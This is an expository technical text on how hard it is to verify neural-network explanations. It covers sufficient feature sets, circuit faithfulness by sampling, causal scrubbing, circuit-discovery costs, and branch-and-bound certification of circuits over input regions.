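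BPP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-third chance of error on any instance. With the gap γ, the search for a small set therefore falls from NP^PP to NP^BPP, because the prover names a set and the verifier checks it by sampling. The tolerance has to be absolute, as it is here, because Barceló and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can estimate the number of completions on which an MLP outputs 1 to within a small percentage of that number. Such an estimate would distinguish zero completions from one.

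### The search remains hard

Sampling does not make small sufficient sets easy to find. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest, even with the gap, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. Returning all d features is always within a factor of d, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result than that.

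The proof turns a formula into a function whose smallest sufficient set is either small or very large. For a formula with 10 variables, δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.1, the reduction replaces each variable with the AND of eight bits, all of them 1 in the input to be explained. Fixing the eight bits makes the variable true, and leaving them random makes it false with probability 255/256. The function outputs 1 if the formula is true or if M additional bits, also 1 in the input, are all 1.

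If some assignment satisfies the formula, the prover fixes the bits of the variables that assignment sets to true. This takes at most 80 features and keeps the output at 1 with probability at least 0.96. Otherwise, the output is 1 only when all M bits are 1, so the prover has to fix all of them. With M = 10,000, even an algorithm that was wrong by a factor of 100 would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

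Bassan and colleagues proved similar limits for ReLU networks with general inputs. For exact sets over a region, even finding a sufficient set whose size is within a factor of about √d of the smallest is Σ2p-hard.

Whether a set is δ-sufficient also depends on the distribution of the random values, much as a circuit's score depends on the ablation. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a faulty boat detector that actually recognizes water. If the random completions come from realistic pictures of boats, they will usually contain water when the boat is fixed, so the boat looks sufficient. With uniform random values, fixing the boat no longer makes water likely, which reveals that the decision depends on the water.

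### One decision or an average over many

Since the smallest sufficient set is too hard to find, a prover might settle for a subset-minimal one. Adding features to an exactly sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal set, though each sufficiency check may still be hard. With tolerance, adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. In the example with three zeros, fixing bits 3 and 4 keeps the output with probability 0.78, but also fixing bit 2, which is 1, lowers this to 0.56. Marcelo Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient set is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the probabilities are easy to compute.

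Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that the problem becomes easier when the guarantee is averaged over inputs. Their global version also draws the input x at random, and requires the probability of keeping the decision, averaged over x, to be at least δ. This is weaker than a guarantee for every input.

For the function "a or b", where a and b are random bits, the table shows how often the output stays the same when the verifier fixes neither bit, only a, or both.

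| Fixed features | For the input a = 0, b = 1 | Averaged over all four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

For the single input, fixing a to 0 makes the output 1 less likely. But the average over inputs cannot fall when another feature is fixed. If q is the probability of output 1 given the fixed features, two random inputs that share those features get the same output with probability q² + (1 − q)². Fixing another feature splits each case into subcases whose values of q average to the old q. Because the expression is convex in q, its average stays the same or rises.

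The average test is therefore monotonic, and greedy removal finds a subset-minimal set. Bassan and colleagues proved that this takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features and, when a fixed dataset supplies the inputs, for any model that runs in polynomial time. For neural networks, the local version stays NP-hard even with such a dataset. Polynomial time can still mean a lot of computation, since with 1,000 examples a greedy pass over 100 features tests 100 candidate sets and compares a million pairs for each. The guarantee covers only the distribution that the dataset represents.

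If the features are also independent, a greedy algorithm approximates the smallest global sufficient set. When the problem is instead to find the fewest features whose random replacement changes enough decisions on average, the approximation factor grows only logarithmically with the dataset's size. The guarantee for sufficient sets is weaker, with an additional term. In the local case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bounded approximation factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset has one example.

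Bassan and colleagues show that some functions of n features have nearly 2ⁿ subset-minimal global sufficient sets. When δ = 1, every function has exactly one, but it contains every feature that can ever affect the output, which may be all n.

### Additive models

The other way to make explanation easier is to restrict the model. A *generalized additive model* applies a separate function to each feature and adds up the results. If the model is a classifier, it then compares the total with a threshold. The functions may be *splines* (smooth curves built from polynomial pieces), small neural networks or sets of decision trees. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) classified the questions that users ask about such models.

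| Question | Additive, few possible values per feature | Additive, splines on real inputs | Additive, networks or trees on real inputs | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | in P | in P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | in P | in P | coNP-hard, in Δ2p | Σ2p-complete |
| Count the completions that keep the decision | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
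| Does this feature never matter, on any input? | coNP-complete | in P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Δ2p contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it gets instant answers to NP questions.

The first two rows follow the perceptron argument. The algorithm finds how far each feature can push the total towards the threshold, then keeps the features that can push it furthest. If a feature has few possible values, the algorithm tries them all, and for splines a formula gives the extreme values. For a component network, finding the lowest output is a verification problem, but the algorithm doesn't have to search over sets of features.

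The problem in the last row stays hard in the first column because a feature with a small effect matters only if some combination of the others brings the total close enough to the threshold. Finding such a combination resembles the subset-sum problem. The counting problem becomes tractable in the first column if the model's coefficients are small integers, so rounding them can help.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, 2026) built an algorithm for additive models in which every component is a neural network. Verification tools first narrow an interval around each component's lowest output, in parallel, until the intervals no longer overlap and the order of the features is certain. A binary search over the sorted features then finds the smallest sufficient set, using about 10 further queries for 1,000 features. A greedy search on an ordinary network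 needs 1,000 queries and guarantees only a subset-minimal set. In their experiments, the algorithm found smaller sets than earlier methods did, and in less time.

People usually interpret these models by plotting each component at sampled points, which can be misleading. Bassan and colleagues give the example of a credit-risk model in which the samples miss a dip in one component. A user would conclude from the plots that another feature guarantees a positive decision, but the dip is deep enough to reverse the decision.

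The additive form also limits what the model can compute. For example, no additive classifier can output the XOR of two bits, because the totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0) would both have to reach the threshold and those for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would both have to stay below it, but the two totals in each case add up to the same number.

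## Checking a circuit on sampled inputs

A verifier can check a circuit by sampling, much as it checks a set of input features. It draws inputs at random, runs the full network and the circuit on each, and averages a score for how well the outputs agree. Faithfulness scores for language models nearly always come from some version of this check, because it requires only forward passes.

### How many inputs an average needs

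Suppose each input gets a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the circuit and the network predict the same next word and 0 if they don't. Let s be the true average score over the distribution that the inputs come from, and ŝ the average over n independent draws. The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is

P(|ŝ − s| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right side is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

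For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the verifier needs about 18,400 inputs (ln 40, about 3.69, divided by 0.0002), or just under 37,000 forward passes. A larger network makes each pass slower but doesn't increase the number of passes.

| Error ε | Inputs at 95% confidence | Inputs at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 381 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 3,800,452 |

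Raising the confidence level takes few additional prompts, but each additional decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many. With 100 prompts, the formula gives an error bound of 0.14, which is too coarse to rank two circuits that score 0.8 and 0.9. The actual error is often smaller because the bound allows for the most variable scores possible.

The guarantee requires a score with known limits. KL divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two next-word distributions, has no upper limit, so a few bad prompts can dominate its average. The formula applies to KL divergence only if the verifier caps its value.

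The circuit must also be fixed before the verifier draws the inputs. A search picks a circuit because it scores well on certain prompts, so its score on those prompts overestimates how well it does on others. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the smallest version of GPT-2 into 32,000 edges, which gives 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits. For every circuit's sample average to be within 0.01 of its true average, δ has to shrink by that factor, and n grows to about 111 million. If only circuits of at most 68 edges are allowed, 2.4 million inputs are enough. Drawing 18,400 fresh inputs after the search has finished takes much less computation.

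### Rare failures

Estimating an average to within 0.01 gives little information about failures rarer than 1%. If the circuit fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures on n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls below 5% when n is at least ln 20 / p, or roughly 3/p. So ruling out a failure rate above one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 3 million random inputs with no failures. If the circuit fails on one input, it takes about 4.7 million in total.

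Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.8 trillion inputs to estimate the failure rate to within one in a million. The test for rare failures needs far fewer because a failure rate close to zero has little variance. The number still grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the limit on the failure rate, so a limit of one in a billion takes 3 billion inputs with no failures.

For a small network, sampling can be slower than checking every input. In the earlier example, a circuit and a network disagree on one of 1,048,576 binary inputs. Finding that input with 95% probability takes about 3.1 million random draws, while checking all 1,048,576 inputs is certain to find it.

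### Causal scrubbing

If the ablation patches in activations from a random donor, the verifier can draw a new donor for each input. The formula for n still holds, but the average is now over pairs of input and donor. This tests whether the components outside the circuit matter. In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues extended the idea to test claims about what the components inside the circuit compute.

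A hypothesis in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of steps that a person can understand, and a map from each step to a part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, the verifier can replace an activation with its value on any other input for which the corresponding step gives the same result. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows:

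1. Draw a reference input and start at the output node.
2. For each node that feeds into the current one and corresponds to a step, draw a new input on which that step has the same value. Compute the node's activation by repeating the procedure with the new input.
3. For the nodes that feed into the current one but have no place in the hypothesis, draw one random input and take all their activations from it.
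4. Compute the current node from these activations.

The verifier averages the network's score over many such runs and compares it with the score of the intact network.

For example, a network might read three numbers and be meant to answer "true" if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D answers "true" if either check succeeds, and node C is irrelevant. If the reference input is (5, 6, 7), D should answer "true", so the algorithm draws another input for which D should also answer "true", such as (8, 0, 4). The first check succeeds on that input and the second fails, so the algorithm gives A an input whose first number is above 3 and B an input whose second number is 3 or less. It chooses everything else at random.

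| Node | Role in the hypothesis | Input it might receive |
|---|---|---|
| A | checks whether the first number is above 3 | (6, 7, 2) |
| B | checks whether the second number is above 3 | (9, 3, 5) |
| C | none | (2, 5, 5) |

D combines the three activations, and the answer should still be "true". If B also depends on the third number, or if C matters, some runs will give the wrong answer and the average score will fall.

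Redwood's researchers tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They rescaled the score so that the intact model gets 100% and a model with shuffled labels gets 0%. Their first claim named the three attention heads that pass information to the output, and two more claims described what those heads depend on. The first and second claims together scored 88%, the first and third scored 84%, and all three scored 72%. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, so it has more ways to fail. They also studied induction, where a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. Their first hypothesis recovered 35% of a two-layer model's performance, and a refined one recovered 86%.

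A scrubbed run takes more compute than an ordinary ablated run. A single run for the most detailed parenthesis hypothesis used activations from up to 51 inputs. In the extreme case, every path through the model gets its own input. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, a path can go through one of a layer's 12 attention heads or skip them all, and can then go through the MLP or skip it. This gives 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths in all, which is why Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their experiments. Hypotheses that leave out most of the model need far fewer inputs, because the omitted parts can take their activations from the same inputs.

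Scrubbing can also raise a model's score when the hypothesis is false. Suppose a model plays a game in which it guesses a bit it cannot compute. In easy rounds a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, and in hard rounds a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy rounds. In hard rounds it answers "I don't know", which earns nothing. If half the rounds are easy, it averages 0.25 points. One false hypothesis is that the model knows the right answer in hard rounds. Under this hypothesis, scrubbing replaces a hard round, half of the time, with an easy round in which the model's guess matches the hard round's right answer. The scrubbed model averages about 2.6 points. A verifier who only looks for a drop in the score would accept the hypothesis, and a gain like this can also hide a loss caused by another mistake. Redwood Research suggested letting an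 adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes much, but did not have a complete procedure.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led his team to stop working on interpretability. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that some explanations of toy models, such as one for modular arithmetic, had held up quite well.

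### Too many joint replacements to try

A resampling test must also specify whether the omitted components share a donor input. Suppose a circuit leaves out k components and the verifier has m donor inputs. For each input, there are m ablated runs if all the omitted components take their values from the same donor, and mᵏ if each can have its own. With 20 omitted components and 10 donors, the second option gives 10²⁰ runs for a single input. With two donors it gives about a million, and each further component doubles the number.

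Trying every combination would show whether the circuit still works under all of them. A fast way to determine this in general is unlikely to exist, because the closely related robustness problem that Adolfi and colleagues studied, defined with zero ablation, is coNP-complete.

Random draws estimate the average score over all combinations. About 18,400 draws give this average to within 0.01, whether there are a million combinations or 10²⁰. But if only one of 2²⁰ combinations breaks the circuit, 18,400 draws find it less than 2% of the time.

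The average also depends on whether components share a donor. In the earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, the circuit containing only the last hidden node matches the network exactly if the other two nodes share a donor. If they have separate donors, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average error is 1/3. Independent donors test the stronger claim that the omitted components don't matter even when their values could never occur together. Causal scrubbing falls between these approaches, using one random input for all the omitted nodes that feed into the same node and separate inputs elsewhere.

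### Forward and backward passes needed for a search

Sampling also determines how much compute a search for a circuit takes. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, applies the one-at-a-time search mentioned earlier to edges, working from the output back to the input. It replaces each edge's activation with the one from a *corrupted* prompt, which lacks the feature under study. For example, the corrupted prompt might have three different names where the original repeats one. If the replacement raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. In a test on GPT-2's completion of year ranges, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

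Each edge takes one forward pass per prompt, so 100 prompts take about 3.2 million passes. ACDC tests each edge only once, and a graph of N nodes has at most N(N − 1)/2 edges, so the number of passes grows at most quadratically with the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) incorrectly describes this growth as exponential. Larger models still require a lot of computation. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Testing them all on 100 prompts would take about 22 hours on hardware that processes 100 prompts per second.

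*Attribution patching* replaces these separate runs with one linear estimate. If L is the score and e the activation on an edge, the effect of patching is approximately

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. One backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients during training, gives ∂L/∂e for every edge at once. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted activations. Syed and colleagues score all the edges in this way and keep the highest-ranked ones.

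The gradient estimate can be far off. Suppose L = ReLU(e − 1), with e = 0 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one. Patching e from 0 to 3 raises L by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Patching from 3 to 0 gives an estimate of −3, while the true change is −2. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. The method also fails if the score is the KL divergence from the intact model, because that divergence is at its minimum on the clean run and every gradient there is zero.

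Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations reduces the error. In the example, the gradients at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the estimate is 1.8. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a variant of edge attribution patching by Michael Hanna and colleagues that uses this method, called *integrated gradients*, to make the circuits more faithful. The variant interpolates between the two prompts and needs a forward and a backward pass at each point.

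CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, doesn't patch anything. It records activations in ordinary forward passes and fits a sparse linear regression that predicts each component from the earlier ones. The edges are the predictors with large enough coefficients. For M inputs and L locations in the network, each with d activations, the regression costs

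O(M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε)),

where ε is how close the solver must come to the best fit. Location ℓ has (ℓ − 1)d predictors and d outputs, so one step of the solver takes about M(ℓ − 1)d² operations. Adding these up over all locations gives M · L(L − 1)d²/2, and the solver needs about 1/√ε steps.

| Method | Passes per pair of clean and corrupted prompts | Total for 32,000 edges and 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
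| ACDC | 1 forward per edge, plus 2 | 3.2 million forward |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 200 forward, 100 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | about 7 forward, 5 backward | about 700 forward, 500 backward |
| CircuitLasso | 2 forward, plus the regression | 200 forward, plus the regression |

Yin and colleagues count only two forward passes and one backward pass for integrated gradients, which leaves out the extra interpolation points. With their count and ε = 10⁻⁴, CircuitLasso with 24 locations in a 12-layer model takes less compute than integrated gradients when prompts are longer than about 32 tokens. This threshold is rough because the formulas ignore constant factors.

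On 16 small transformers with known circuits and the "John and Mary" task, CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per task, attribution patching took 33.7 and the integrated-gradients variant took 49.1. They averaged 3.16, 3.61 and 2.98 wrong or missing edges, respectively. These errors are large, since the 16 known circuits have only 2 to 8 edges each.

The largest model tested, Gemma-2-9B, has 9 billion parameters. On this model, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select features for predicting people's professions from their biographies, while a method based on interventions took 908 seconds. These times are for selecting features at a single layer, not for finding a whole circuit.

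A regression finds activations that vary together, but one may not influence the other. In GPT-2, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words like "himself" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. The results of a fast search therefore still need to be checked. Syed and colleagues suggest running attribution patching first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. If 1,000 edges remain, ACDC needs about 100,000 passes for 100 prompts, compared with 3.2 million without the first step.

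### What a sampled score depends on

Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the error from sampling a limited number of inputs. The score itself can change greatly with the choice of ablation and metric. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separates the edges of hand-found circuits from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is random guessing.

| Task | Corrupted activations, KL divergence | Corrupted activations, task-specific metric | Zero ablation, KL divergence |
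|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Year ranges | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| "John and Mary" | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

Corrupted activations did better than zero ablation on all three tasks. But on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation and did poorly with corrupted activations. The hand-found circuits may contain mistakes, so scores against them measure agreement with earlier researchers more than correctness.

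Two tests can both use clean and corrupted prompts and still differ. A researcher can run the clean prompt and patch everything outside the circuit with corrupted activations, or run the corrupted prompt and patch the circuit's components with clean ones. Miller and colleagues point out that the second test lets clean information travel along edges that aren't in the circuit.

Averages can also hide errors. The faithfulness criterion of Kevin Wang and colleagues compares the circuit's average score with the model's. In the "John and Mary" task, the score is the gap between the raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. If the model's gap is 3 on every prompt, while the circuit's is 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest, the averages match even though the circuit gives both names the same raw score on half the prompts. Measuring the size of the difference between the circuit and the model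 on each prompt, and then averaging, avoids this.

A sampled score also applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. The "John and Mary" prompts come from 15 sentence templates, and drawing 18,400 of them with different names doesn't test the circuit on any other template. Sun found that Gemma-2-2B adds numbers with noticeably different circuits depending on how many digits each number has. If the verifier draws both numbers uniformly from 0 to 99,999,999, 81% of the problems have two eight-digit numbers and about one in 10¹⁴ has two single-digit numbers, so a circuit that failed only on single-digit sums would almost certainly pass. When inputs come from a continuous region, no sample can cover them all, and checking the rest requires a verification tool or a proof.

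Finally, many circuits can pass the same test. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (NeurIPS 2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. If a circuit of 1,000 edges includes 200 that can be removed in any combination with little effect, then 2²⁰⁰ circuits, or about 10⁶⁰, would pass. Testing on more samples would make each circuit's score more precise, but it wouldn't show which circuit describes how the model works. Similarly, causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they allow exactly the same replacements.

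## Certifying a circuit over a region of inputs

Verification tools can cover a continuous region because they compute bounds on every neuron that hold for all inputs in the region. If these bounds are too loose to settle the claim, the tools split the problem into cases and compute bounds for each one.

### Passing bounds through the layers

Consider again Bollig's network, which computes the larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(−x₂), and its output is h₁ + h₂ − h₃. If x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to 1, the output never exceeds 1. Suppose a tool has to prove only that it stays below 1.2.

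The simplest method passes intervals forward. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, while h₂ and h₃ lie between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 2 + 1 − 0 = 3. This bound is valid but loose, because h₁ reaches 2 only at x₂ = −1 and h₂ reaches 1 only at x₂ = 1.

Linear bounds are tighter because they preserve the dependence on the inputs. If the number z that enters a ReLU lies between a negative l and a positive u, then

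αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for every α between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives h₁ ≤ 2(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/3, h₂ ≤ (x₂ + 1)/2 and h₃ ≥ −αx₂. Substituting these into the output gives

output ≤ (2/3)x₁ + (α − 1/6)x₂ + 7/6.

With α = 0 the right side is at most 2, and with α = 1/6 it is at most 11/6, or about 1.83. The tool can search for the best α by gradient steps, and every α it tries gives a valid bound. But no α brings the bound below 1.2, so bounds alone do not prove the claim.

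### Branching on undecided neurons

The looseness comes from undecided neurons, whose input can be positive or negative within the region. All three hidden neurons in the example are undecided. If the sign is fixed, the neuron is linear and its bound is exact, so the tool picks an undecided neuron and considers the two signs separately.

| Case | What the network computes | Upper bound | Below 1.2? |
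|---|---|---|---|
| whole region | three undecided neurons | 1.83 | no |
| x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ | 1 | yes |
| x₂ ≥ 0 | h₁ + x₂, with h₁ undecided | 1.5 | no |
| x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ | 1 | yes |
| x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₂ | 1 | yes |

Three cases prove the claim, even though three neurons have eight possible sign patterns. If the claim were that the output stays below 1.6, two cases would be enough, because the bound of 1.5 would already prove it for x₂ ≥ 0. This method, called *branch and bound*, splits only as often as the claim's margin requires.

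Proving a margin can require splitting on the sign of every input. Suppose a network has n inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons for each input, both of which compute ReLU(xᵢ). The output adds one neuron of each pair and subtracts the other, so it is always 0. A tool that bounds each neuron separately can't prove that the output stays below 0.4 until it has split on the sign of every input. Without a split on xᵢ, its upper bound on one neuron at xᵢ = 0 is ½ and its lower bound on the other is 0, so it can't rule out an output of ½. The proof therefore has 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for 10 pairs and more than a billion for 30. A tool that merged identical neurons would finish immediately, but trained networks rarely contain such an obvious shortcut.

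A branch-and-bound tool therefore proves the claim, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. A time-out is not evidence for or against the claim. Some time-outs are unavoidable unless P = NP, since verification is coNP-complete.

Exact verification can remain hard without the exactly balanced weights that the pairs above depend on. Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, unless BPP contains all of NP, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every network an adversary chooses, even after random noise shifts every weight and bias. The original values lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0005. The proof turns formulas into networks with one hidden layer. The largest output is higher for a satisfiable formula than for one far from satisfiable, by an amount that grows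 with the number of clauses, so the noise almost never changes the answer.

### What current tools can prove

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs tools on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams, which entered 13 tools, and 24 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a claim and a time limit, which averaged about 141 seconds.

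| Tool | Proved | Violated | Total | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds computed on a graphics processor with branch and bound, and it solved 94% of the instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for a violation by gradient search and then tries linear bounds, without branching. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Branching seems to matter mainly for proofs, although some of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

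The 94% is a success rate on selected benchmarks, not on arbitrary networks. Researchers propose the benchmarks, participants vote on which ones belong in the main track, and the time limits for a benchmark normally add up to at most six hours. The organizers' figures for a harder set come from six image classifiers trained specifically to make verification easier, with 10,000 claims per network. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 claims (5%), and on 14% of the claims for one network. The time-outs alone took about 35 days of computing.

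Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The networks in the competition range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but many of the claims concern small changes to a single image. The networks in a benchmark for vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The number of neurons the region leaves undecided matters more. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites an existing network as an equivalent one with more undecided neurons, which makes the same claim harder to prove.

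### Placing the circuit beside the network

Hadad and colleagues certify circuits with a combined network like the one described earlier, which they call a Siamese encoding. One half runs the full network and the other runs the ablated one, both on the same input. The combined network outputs both sets of scores, or 20 numbers for a ten-class classifier. The tool must then prove that the two scores for the correct class differ by at most δ throughout the region.

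The encoding can create the kind of pairs described above. A circuit neuron in the first hidden layer has the same value in both halves, so its contributions to the difference may cancel. Separate bounds on the two copies do not cancel, so the tool may have to branch to prove an equality that follows directly from the construction. The latest version of the competition's input format lets a claim refer to several networks, so researchers don't have to build the combined network by hand, but this difficulty remains.

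To certify a circuit under patching, Hadad and colleagues run the full-network half on an input z that ranges over a region, and the circuit half on a fixed input x. Each component outside the circuit takes the value it has in the full network on z. The tool has to prove that, for every z in the region, the circuit's score for the correct class stays within δ of the full network's score on x.

In Bollig's network, take the circuit {h₁, h₂}, the fixed input (5, 3) and a region in which z₂ ranges from −1 to 3. The patched circuit outputs 5 − ReLU(−z₂), which lies between 4 and 5, so it fails for δ = 0.5 and passes for δ = 1. Under zero ablation, the circuit's output is exactly 5, so it would pass at any tolerance.

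A version with three parallel networks certifies both properties at once. One copy of the full network supplies the patched values, another supplies the correct scores, and the third is the circuit.

### Experiments on four vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tested the first encoding on four small networks: classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, also called feature channels, in the other three.

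Each circuit had to explain a group of three test images, which came from the same class in the three classification tasks. Each dataset had 100 groups, except the traffic signs, which had 129. For each group, the researchers ran the greedy search twice, with zero ablation. One run tested the circuit only on the three images. The other used α,β-CROWN to certify it for every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from one of the three. They then used the same tool to check whether the circuits from the first run also stay within δ over the whole region.

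| Dataset | Components | ε | δ | Sampled circuits: size | Sampled circuits: hold over region | Certified circuits: size | Certified circuits: search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

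(Hadad and colleagues also give 31 as the number of neurons in the MNIST network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

All the certified circuits hold over the whole region by construction, since the search removes a component only after the tool has proved that the smaller circuit still passes. The informative results are the low percentages for the sampled circuits and the small difference in size. On MNIST, an average of 4.1 neurons appear only in the certified circuit and 0.8 only in the sampled one.

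However, the sampled circuits were tested on only three images, which is a weak test. A search that also tried a few hundred random or adversarial changes to the images would probably have found circuits that hold more often, and would still have taken far less time than certification.

The searches that tested only the three images took less than a second. The long times for certified circuits cover a whole search, with one test for each component, and average about 18 seconds per test on MNIST and 41 on CIFAR-10. Checking a finished circuit takes only one test. When Hadad and colleagues checked the finished sampled circuits, the tool failed to answer within its limit of 45 seconds of branching in only 1% of cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on GTSRB and 5% on TaxiNet. They left these cases out of the percentages they reported for these circuits.

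The results depend strongly on the size of the region. On MNIST, 46% of the sampled circuits hold at ε = 0.005 and none hold at ε = 0.05. The certified circuits get larger as the region grows, until they leave out little of the network. They contain on average 28.8 of the 34 neurons on MNIST at ε = 0.05, and 7.9 of the 8 filters on TaxiNet at ε = 0.01.

The share of circuits that pass also depends on how agreement is measured. The condition in the table limits only the score for the correct class, so it doesn't guarantee that the circuit and the network choose the same class. On MNIST, when Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. When they required every score to stay within 4 of the network's, only 6% passed.

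### Experiments with patched activations

In a second experiment, the greedy search tested circuits under zero ablation, mean ablation or certified patching, in which the patched values could come from any image within ε of the one the circuit runs on.

| Dataset | ε | δ | Zero ablation: size, hold | Mean ablation: size, hold | Certified: size | Certified: search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
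| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2 | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The percentages for CIFAR-10 are uncertain because 31% of the checks timed out, even with a limit of 120 seconds, and the table leaves them out. The figure for zero ablation, 46.4%, would fall to about 32% if all of those checks counted as failures and rise to 63% if they all counted as successes. The circuits also contain about 65 of the 72 filters, so they explain little about how the network works.

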